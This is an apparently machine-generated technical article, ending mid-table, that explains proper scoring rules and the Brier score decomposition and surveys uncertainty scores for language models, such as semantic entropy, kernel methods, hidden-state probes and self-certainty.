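# New uncertainty metrics for language models and how to validate them against proper scoring rules

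## What is an uncertainty score, and what is a proper scoring rule?

Uncertainty quantification for language models assigns a question or an answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the model is less sure. Software built around a model can use this score to decide when to withhold an answer, ask the user what a vague question meant, or send a problem back for longer reasoning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes these uses in a survey of the field. Researchers have proposed many such scores, from the spread of the next-word probabilities to the outputs of classifiers applied to a network's internal activations.

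Evaluating an uncertainty score requires a second number that measures how well the score agrees with what turned out to be true. For forecasts given as probabilities, statisticians have had a well-understood family of such measures for decades, called proper scoring rules. They developed in weather forecasting, where a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain and the next day it either rains or it doesn't.

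### From tokens to answers to meanings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, the network computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding procedure then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $x$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

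$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Long answers have tiny probabilities just because they are long. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003, even though each token has the same probability in both answers.

The full distribution over answers is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $T$ allow on the order of $V^T$ possible sequences (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*). But we can sample from it. If the decoding procedure draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, the same question yields different answers on different runs, and the frequencies of those answers roughly estimate the distribution.

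That picture is a distribution over strings of text, and many strings can have the same meaning. Liang and colleagues use the pair "10 cents" and "\$0.10", which differ in every token but give the same answer. Suppose a model, asked for a price ten times, writes "10 cents" four times, "\$0.10" three times and "15 cents" three times. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 over wordings, and 0.7 and 0.3 over meanings, which is much less spread out. The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, it is 1.09 for the three wordings and 0.61 for the two meanings. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings, which is 0.61 in this example.

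Computing the entropy requires a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Liang and colleagues list three common methods: a model trained on textual inference that checks whether each answer implies the other, a language model used to judge whether the answers match, and a measure of distance between numerical representations of the sentences. Each method can make mistakes, which carry over into the entropy.

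### Three things called "metrics"

Papers in this area use the word "metric" for three things that serve different purposes, which causes a good deal of confusion. The 0.61 above is an uncertainty score, computed without knowing the actual price.

A correctness function marks an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The comparison can be as crude as checking whether the two strings are identical. If the reference is "\$0.10", an exact-match check marks "10 cents" wrong, while a judge that compares meanings marks it right. The label can therefore change even when the model, the question and the uncertainty score stay the same.

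An evaluation metric measures how good uncertainty scores are, using the scores and right-or-wrong marks for a whole set of questions. The Brier score and AUROC, both defined below, are evaluation metrics. A claim such as "semantic entropy scores 0.75" depends on an uncertainty score, a correctness function, and an evaluation metric, and it means little until the reader knows all three.

Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using the terms target, criterion and metric. The target is what the uncertainty score should predict. This is usually whether an answer is correct, but it might instead be whether the answer is faithful to a document the user supplied. The criterion is the rule for judging whether each answer meets the target, and the metric measures how well the score tracks those judgments. Most work in their survey uses correctness as the target but leaves the criterion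 implicit, so results based on exact match and meaning equivalence are presented together as though they measured the same thing.

### Spread in the model, confidence in the answer

Liang and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which much of the literature treats as interchangeable. They define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's own predictions. It has no ground truth, because no external fact determines how much a given model's predictions should vary on a given question. Ten samples may give a poor estimate of the entropy that a thousand would give, but that error depends only on the model's predictions and not on the correct answer to the question.

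Confidence is the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct. A single result can't show that a confidence of 0.7 is wrong, because 0.7 is compatible with both a correct and an incorrect answer, but a few hundred results can. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to that many answers, about 70 per cent of them should be correct. If only half are, the confidence was too high.

The spread of a model's answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. Liang and colleagues put two questions to a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematics problem, the sampled answers were wrong but agreed with one another, so the spread over meanings was low. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although the answers all took the same stance. Anyone who reads low spread as high confidence is assuming that a model's answers vary more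 when they are wrong. That may well be true for a given model and kind of question, but testing it requires answers that have been marked for correctness.

### Penalties that make honesty the best policy

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that forecasters find it easier to analyse how a forecast will affect their grade than to analyse the weather, so they hedge by announcing something other than what they expect. He wanted a grading scheme that gave them no reason to hedge. His solution for probability forecasts was to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

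Let $r$ be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier penalty is $(y - r)^2$. Now suppose the true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 pays $0.3^2 = 0.09$ when the answer is right and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ when it is wrong, so on average

$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21.$$

A forecaster who reports 0.9 pays only 0.01 when the answer is right, but 0.81 when it is wrong:

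$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25.$$

Exaggeration costs 0.04 per answer. Timidity costs as much, since a report of 0.5 also averages 0.25. For any true probability $q$ the algebra is short:

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$. The choice of $r$ affects only $(r-q)^2$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $r = q$.

It would be easy to suppose that any sensible measure of distance has this property. Most don't. Take the plain gap $|y - r|$ without the square. With a true probability of 0.7 its expected value is $0.7(1-r) + 0.3r = 0.7 - 0.4r$, which keeps falling as $r$ rises. The honest report costs 0.42 and a report of complete certainty costs 0.30, so a developer who tuned a model on this measure would be training it to overclaim. The same defect appears with continuous quantities in the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005),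 in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show to be improper "despite its intuitive appeal". (Their technical report became a 2007 journal article, the standard modern reference.)

The general definition covers any finite number of outcomes. A forecast is a list of probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_m)$, and a scoring rule assigns a penalty $\ell(p, i)$ when the forecast was $p$ and outcome $i$ occurred. If the true distribution is $q$, the expected penalty is

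$$L(p, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \, \ell(p, i).$$

The rule is proper if $L(q, q) \le L(p, q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so no report does better on average than the true one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$, so every other report does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards that a forecaster wants to maximise, which only reverses the signs. They trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least I. J. Good in 1952.

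Many people use proper scoring rules without calling them that. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, Gruber (2025) gives squared error in regression and cross-entropy loss in classification as everyday examples, and cross-entropy is another name for the log score.

### The log, Brier and zero-one scores

Three scoring rules matter most for what follows. In the table, $p$ is the forecast, $q$ is the true distribution, $i$ is the outcome that occurred, and $\delta_{ij}$ equals 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

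| Rule | Penalty $\ell(p, i)$ | Lowest expected penalty | Extra cost of reporting $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\log p_i$ | $-\sum_j q_j \log q_j$ (Shannon entropy) | $\sum_j q_j \log (q_j / p_j)$ |
| Brier | $\sum_j (\delta_{ij} - p_j)^2$ | $1 - \sum_j q_j^2$ (Gini index) | $\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$ |
| Zero-one | 0 if $i$ is the likeliest outcome under $p$, otherwise 1 | $1 - \max_j q_j$ | $\max_j q_j - q_k$, with $k$ the likeliest outcome under $p$ |

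The Brier penalty in the table sums the squared gaps over all outcomes, as Brier's original formula did, and ranges from 0 to 2. With two outcomes, the sum counts the same squared gap twice, once for "right" and once for "wrong", so it is double the $(y-r)^2$ in the worked example. Most work on language models uses the single squared gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, and so do the examples from here on unless otherwise noted. Both versions are called the "Brier score", so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which one each paper uses.

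The zero-one score is the error rate of a forecaster who always bets on the outcome they report as most likely. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, any report above 0.5, whether 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, has an expected score of 0.3, and any report below 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7. The rule is proper because no report has a lower expected error than the true probability, but it is not strictly proper because other reports tie with it. Accuracy, the most common metric in machine learning, therefore gives a forecaster no reason to misreport probabilities, but also no reason to report them truthfully beyond identifying the most likely outcome.

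The log score is the only proper scoring rule, up to scaling and a term that depends on the outcome alone, that uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call this property locality. Computing the Brier penalty for a sentence would mean summing squared probabilities over all $V^T$ sequences, while the log penalty requires only the probability of that sentence, which the model has already produced. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason that developers train language models on the log score. They avoid the sum over sequences by applying the Brier score to each next-token prediction separately, where there are only $V$ options. Reporting the true probabilities is still optimal, because correct token probabilities multiply to give correct sequence probabilities. Models that they trained or fine-tuned this way often generated better text.

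A language model trained on a strictly proper scoring rule would, if it minimised its loss perfectly, give the true probability of each next token in a body of text. These probabilities don't settle how confident to be in a statement, because a model could learn exactly how often people write a sentence without providing an estimate of how often it is true.

The log score also has no upper limit, whereas the single-gap Brier score is at most 1. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite log penalty. Shao and colleagues note that critics have objected to this sensitivity to very small probabilities.

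A result due to Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains such differences. Suppose someone accepts a model's answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold $c$, and suffers a loss of $c$ for each wrong answer accepted and $1 - c$ for each right answer rejected. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no forecasts is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds, so choosing a rule means choosing how much each threshold matters. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is largest near 0 and 1, and the zero-one score puts all its weight on a threshold of one half.

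### Entropy plus divergence

The identity for the Brier score split the expected penalty into a part that depends on the truth alone and a part that measures how far the report strays from it. Every proper rule splits this way, as long as the quantities are finite:

$$L(p, q) = \underbrace{L(q, q)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{L(p, q) - L(q, q)}_{D(p, q)}.$$

The term $H(q)$ is the generalised entropy of the rule, the lowest expected penalty that the rule allows when the truth is $q$. The term $D(p, q)$ is the divergence, the extra expected penalty for reporting $p$ instead of $q$. The equation itself is trivial, but it becomes informative when the rule is proper, because $D$ is then never negative. If the rule is strictly proper, $D$ is zero only for the honest report. For the log score, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the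 true probability is 0.7 and the report is 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.61 of entropy plus 0.15 of divergence under the log score, and 0.21 plus 0.04 under the Brier score.

Each rule therefore has its own measure of a distribution's uncertainty, and the three measures can rank distributions differently. For example, one model might split its probability evenly between two answers, while another gives 0.72 to one answer and 0.028 to each of ten others. Shannon entropy is much higher for the second model (1.24 versus 0.69). The Gini index is slightly higher for the first (0.50 versus 0.47), and so is one minus the largest probability, by a wider margin (0.50 versus 0.28). Language models often spread some of their probability over many rare answers, so this case is not unusual.

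The route from rule to entropy also runs backwards. Take any concave function $H$ of a single probability, meaning one whose graph bends downwards or is straight but never bends upwards. Then the penalties

$$\ell(r, 1) = H(r) + (1-r)H'(r), \qquad \ell(r, 0) = H(r) - rH'(r)$$

form a proper scoring rule with $H$ as its generalised entropy. Putting in $H(r) = r(1-r)$, whose slope is $1 - 2r$, gives $(1-r)^2$ and $r^2$, which is the Brier score again.

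When the true probability is $q$ and the report is $r$, the expected penalty is $H(r) + (q-r)H'(r)$, which is the height at $q$ of the tangent to the curve $H$ at $r$. A concave curve lies on or below all its tangents, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting $r = q$, where the tangent meets the curve. If the curve has no straight segments, every other report's tangent lies above the curve at $q$, so the rule is strictly proper. The zero-one entropy, $1 - \max(q, 1-q)$, consists of two straight segments that meet at $q = 1/2$. All reports on the same side of $1/2$ share a tangent, so 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 receive the same expected penalty.

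*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general characterisation of this kind, for finite sets of outcomes. The statistician L. J. Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of personal probability, in which a scoring rule is used to get people to reveal what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version of Savage's result and extended it to general outcome spaces. There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for each strictly concave entropy (up to technical conditions), so propriety alone does not determine which one to use.

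Machine-learning researchers use each of these two terms as a measure of uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) treats the entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the true probabilities, and the divergence as epistemic uncertainty, the extra loss that comes from not knowing them. Nobody knows the true probabilities $q$ for a question put to a language model, but researchers can compute the entropy of the model's own distribution.

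Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, distinguish subjective risk from objective risk. Subjective risk, a notion they take from Savage, is the expected penalty calculated with the model's own beliefs as the probabilities of the outcomes. Objective risk uses the true distribution. If a model gives an answer probability 0.9, its subjective Brier risk is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which is its entropy under the Brier score. If the answer is right only 70 per cent of the time, the objective risk is 0.25. Entropy is therefore the average penalty the model would receive if the world matched its beliefs, and overconfidence lowers that entropy while raising the objective risk.

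### Splitting the Brier score: calibration and resolution

For real questions, we can observe frequencies but not true probabilities. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to divide an observed Brier score into three parts that can be calculated from the forecasts and outcomes alone. Murphy called them reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Calibration error" is a better name for the reliability term, since a large value is bad, and calling the last term "base-rate uncertainty" avoids confusion with the uncertainty scores.

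Suppose a model gives $N$ answers and attaches to each one of $K$ distinct confidence values. Let $n_k$ be the number of answers with confidence $c_k$, let $a_k$ be the fraction of them that are right, and let $\bar{a}$ be the fraction right overall. Within group $k$ the outcomes are ones and zeros with average $a_k$, so the identity used earlier applies with $a_k$ in place of the true probability. The average penalty in the group is

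$$(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1 - a_k).$$

Averaging over groups, weighted by size, gives

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration error. For the other sum, note that the weighted average of the $a_k$ is $\bar{a}$, and that the weighted average of their squares is $\bar{a}^2$ plus their variance. Substituting both,

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

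Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.5. In the first group 40 answers are right, and in the second 20 are. The observed frequency of correct answers is therefore 0.8 in the first group, 0.4 in the second, and 0.6 overall.

- Calibration error: both groups are overconfident by 0.1, so the term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.
- Resolution: both groups lie 0.2 away from the overall frequency, so the term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.
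- Base-rate uncertainty: $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

The Brier score is $0.01 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21$. Averaging the hundred penalties directly gives the same result, since 40 penalties of 0.01, 10 of 0.81 and 50 of 0.25 add up to 21, and $21/100 = 0.21$.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an interpretation that makes the terms easier to remember. Replacing each confidence with the frequency observed in its group, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.5 becomes 0.4, lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. This drop of 0.01 is the calibration error. If the model had instead stated 0.6 for every answer, the best it could do without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, it would have scored 0.24. The resolution is the difference between 0.24 and 0.20, which is 0.04.

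The constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to trust. It also scores worse than the original forecasts, even though those were overconfident. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, repeats what meteorologists had long known, that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't also need to have resolution. Brier wrote in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0 or 1.

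The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution in the same way. For example, if a model's answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a lookup table can replace 0.9 with 0.8. Relabelling the confidences won't help if high-confidence answers are right no more often than low-confidence ones.

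Comparing raw Brier scores can be misleading because they include base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the outcomes. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a base-rate term of 0.09. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, its Brier score is also 0.09, far better than the 0.21 of the example, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Giving two language models the same questions does not meet this condition, because each model is forecasting whether its own answers are correct, so the outcomes still differ.

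Murphy's formula assumes that confidences take a few repeated values, whereas computed confidences usually differ from one answer to the next. They are therefore commonly sorted into bins, but the formula's three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert gives an example with 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before, which had a Brier score of 0.139. With five bins, the discrepancy was under 0.0001. The choice of recalibration method mattered far more. Bin frequencies gave a calibration error of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125, while a smooth logistic curve fitted to the same forecasts gave 0.010 and 0.113. The sample is very small, and frequencies from bins of four to eight cases can reflect noise. Still, the calibration error more than halved while the total score did not change, so a calibration error reported on its own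 should come with the method used to compute it.

Scores from other proper rules split in the same way, a general result that Siegert credits to Bröcker. For the 100 answers under the log score, the split is $0.032 - 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.619$. The two groups no longer contribute equally to the calibration error, although each is overconfident by 0.1. The penalty is 0.044 for claiming 0.9 when the frequency is 0.8, but only 0.020 for claiming 0.5 when it is 0.4, because the log score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

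### Grading by rank alone

Proper scoring rules require a probability. An entropy of 1.24 must be converted into one before anyone can compute its Brier score. Most tests of uncertainty scores avoid this conversion by grading only how a score ranks the answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1.

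If the uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, AUROC for the 100 answers is 0.71. It stays at 0.71 after recalibration lowers the confidences from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.4, because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

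## Which new uncertainty scores have been proposed, and what is the argument for each?

Ranking tests such as AUROC work with any numeric score, so researchers can build uncertainty scores from almost anything a language model computes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests 46 of them. There is no agreed definition of what the scores should estimate, and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) points out that many are heuristics that fit no theoretical framework. Researchers usually justify a new score by criticizing an older one.

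### Token and sequence probabilities

The simplest score for a single answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, which equals the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens. For a question as a whole, the corresponding score is predictive entropy, the Shannon entropy of the distribution over every answer the model could give. Nobody can compute that sum exactly. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, estimated it for translation and speech recognition by drawing $S$ answers and averaging:

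$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{T_s}\log p(x^{(s)}),$$

where $T_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$. Dividing by $T_s$ is called length normalisation. It removes the penalty that long answers pay merely for being long: an answer of ten tokens at 0.9 scores 0.105, and so does one of a hundred.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, and they found little theoretical justification for it. When a trivia question calls for one or two words, a long reply may well indicate that the model is uncertain, and dividing by length removes that information.

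Perplexity is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token, so ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a perplexity of 1.11. It ranks answers in the same order as that average. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) wanted a score for picking the best of many candidate answers to one question. On competition mathematics problems, they found that perplexity did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones and favoured responses that contained no answer.

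Their replacement, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at each step, including those the model did not pick. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over the $T$ positions in the answer:

$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big).$$

The divergence is zero for a flat distribution and larger when the model is more certain, so the uncertainty score is its negative. Other formulas also fit the idea that certainty means distance from a flat distribution. Kang and colleagues tried the Gini index, Shannon entropy and the exponential of entropy as well, and they chose the divergence because it gave the best accuracy with many candidate responses.

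The choice matters because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and compare a near-tie, with probabilities 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001, to a distribution with a clear favourite, with probabilities 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03. Entropy is lower, meaning more certain, for the clear favourite (0.40 against 0.71). But self-certainty is higher for the near-tie (2.42 against 1.27), because the two almost impossible tokens dominate the average. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all of the average comes from tokens the model would never produce. Only testing can show whether their probabilities carry useful information.

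### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because entropy over wordings treats a change of phrasing as a change of answer, as with "10 cents" and "\$0.10". Their own example is the capital of France: if a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over wordings and 0.33 over meanings. The calculation has three steps:

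1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Attach the question to each answer, and use an entailment model to check whether each answer implies the other. The question has to be there because "Paris" alone asserts nothing.
3. Group the answers that imply each other, add up the probabilities in each group, and take the entropy over groups.

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the entailment check was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

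"Semantic entropy" refers to more than one formula. The 2023 estimate averages $-\log p$ over groups with equal weight. Taken literally, that yields 1.20 for groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each group by its probability, which yields 0.33 for the same groups. It also rescales the group probabilities to sum to one, because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than that. For example, two paraphrases that each have an average token probability of 0.8 would add up to 1.6. A third version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the fraction of samples in each group, so it works with models that return only text.

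Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so its semantic entropy will be low.

### Graphs and kernels over sampled answers

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about whether they mean the same thing. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which are similar but not the same. The judgments can also be inconsistent. An entailment model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and then the groups depend on the order of comparison. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) proposed scores that keep the degrees of similarity and don't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

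They treat the $m$ sampled answers as points in a network and join each pair with a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, usually the entailment probability averaged over both directions. The degree of an answer, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, measures how much support it has from the others. With $W$ the matrix of weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees, the normalised graph Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ are its eigenvalues, the score is

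$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

When every weight is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, $U$ is the number of groups. Otherwise it can fall between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity $s$, $U$ equals $1 + (1-s)/(1+s)$, which is 2 for unrelated answers, 1 for identical ones and 1.33 when $s = 0.5$.

The same matrix provides simpler scores. One minus the average of all the $w_{ij}$ measures how far apart the answers are, and $d_i/m$ is a score for a single answer. Eccentricity uses eigenvectors of the Laplacian as coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a score such as 10 or 0.4 is hard to interpret without recalibration.

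Kernel language entropy extends semantic entropy to account for degrees of similarity between answers. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) consider two models whose answers form three groups with identical probabilities. Semantic entropy is the same for both models, even though the groups are unrelated for one and closely related for the other. To distinguish them, the method builds a weighted network as before, takes the plain Laplacian $L = D - W$, and computes a matrix called the heat kernel, $K = e^{-tL}$. Its entries describe how much heat placed on one answer would reach another after time $t$ if heat flowed faster along stronger links. The method then scales $K$ so that its diagonal sums to one and takes the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states.

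Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy changes only the source of the weights. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, object that an entailment model must process every pair of answers separately, and that its three labels (entailment, neutral, contradiction) are too coarse to measure similarity. They convert each answer, together with its question, into a vector with a text-embedding model, and set

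$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The Laplacian, the heat kernel and the setting $t = 0.3$ are unchanged. *CSS* (2024) had already used embeddings from a text encoder in the Laplacian and degree formulas.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Sankalpana and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.7, found 0.1 best throughout, and say there is no principled rule for choosing it. Two answers at a distance of 0.3 have a similarity of 0.01 with $\sigma = 0.1$, compared with 0.91 with $\sigma = 0.7$. The best setting therefore counts little besides near-identical answers as similar, which is close to the yes-or-no grouping that kernel methods were meant to replace. It was also the lowest value tried, so an even lower one might do better.

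Semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and kernel entropy can all start from the same table of pairwise entailment probabilities, and building that table takes most of the computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that anyone who has computed one of these scores might as well compute the rest and combine them into a single confidence.

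### Hidden states

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *INSIDE* that a model loses semantic information when it turns its internal activations into words, so uncertainty is better measured from the activations than from the text. Their EigenScore takes the hidden vector of the last token at a middle layer for each of ten sampled answers. It computes the ten-by-ten covariance matrix between these vectors, adds 0.001 to the diagonal, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues. If the answers mean much the same, their vectors nearly coincide and most eigenvalues are close to 0.001, with logarithms around −6.9. Varied answers spread the vectors out and raise the average.

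This still measures disagreement between samples, so a repeated mistake would again look like certainty. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by clipping the most extreme activations during generation, on the theory that extreme values cause overconfident and repetitive output.

A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden vector whether an answer is right. Researchers fit it to a few hundred or a few thousand answers marked right or wrong. SAPLMA, as Bakman and colleagues describe it, uses the activations of the last token. Because a probe doesn't depend on disagreement between sampled answers, it can in principle detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. On the mathematics problem where Qwen's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, Liang and colleagues found the hidden state close to a direction associated with uncertainty, but this is one example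 from a very small model.

A classifier may perform worse on questions unlike those in its training set. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on hidden states from one dataset, and its performance fell when they applied it to another. They propose semantic entropy partly because it needs no labels.

### Reweighting tokens by relevance

Another line of work returns to token probabilities and examines which tokens should count. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" really matters, but the model may be least sure about "of".

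Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a separate sentence-similarity model to measure how much the sentence's meaning changes. These changes, rescaled to sum to one, are the token weights. Suppose the four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and weights 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. The unweighted average of $-\log p$ is 0.51, and the second token, "of", contributes nearly four fifths of that. The weighted score is 0.19.

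SAR also has a version for whole answers, which raises the probability of an answer when other likely answers resemble it. It serves the same purpose as the grouping in semantic entropy, but without sorting answers into separate groups. The argument for it is again that entailment models are unreliable. In a manual check of 120 questions with long answers, Duan and colleagues judged about 36.7 per cent of the entailment predictions undesirable.

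Bakman and colleagues describe MARS as an average of token log-probabilities, weighted by how important each token is for answering the question. A later method, LARS, replaces the hand-made formula with a small network trained on the question, the tokens and their probabilities, but it needs answers labelled for correctness.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies Nikitin and colleagues' kernel calculation to the candidate tokens at each position rather than to complete answers. In the paper's example, a model has written "and \$1," and is uncertain whether "699" or "499" comes next, which is a question of fact. Uncertainty between "an" and "the" a few words later concerns only phrasing, but ordinary token entropy may be just as high.

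The method uses counts from Wikipedia instead of an entailment model to decide which candidates contradict each other. Tokens that often appear next to the same neighbours, such as two prices, can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats shared neighbours as evidence of contradiction. Synonyms can also replace each other, even though they don't contradict. Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs and report that synonyms scored as far less contradictory than other related words.

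The final step multiplies in the model's own probabilities, which kernel language entropy does not do. The score can be high only if the candidates conflict and the model is undecided between them. Two candidates at 0.5 each give 0.69 if they contradict each other completely, and close to zero if they are fully compatible and the diffusion time is long. Combining the token scores, for example by averaging, gives one number for each claim in a longer text, so a user can distrust one claim, such as a price, without discarding the whole answer.

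The method was proposed partly for its speed. It ran at least 8.2 times faster than competing methods that use entailment models, but performed slightly worse on average than the best of them.

### Asking the model

P(True) is obtained by asking the model whether its answer is correct, whereas sampling-based scores use agreement between answers as a sign of correctness. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison, the model first samples several answers. It is then shown all of them and asked whether the most probable one is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability that it replies "a". The prompt can also include up to 20 solved examples from labelled data, each with the correct verdict.

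Verbal confidence is simpler still, since the prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1. Neither method depends on the model giving different answers on different runs, so in principle both can help detect mistakes the model makes consistently. But the same network produces the answer and judges it, so a misconception that led to a wrong answer may also make the model confident in it. Both methods return a confidence, as a logistic probe does, so the Brier score can be applied directly to their output.

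The scores also differ in what they require, which often settles which ones a developer can use.

| Score | Needs from the model | Answers per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the generated tokens | One | None |
| Self-certainty | Full next-token distributions | One | None |
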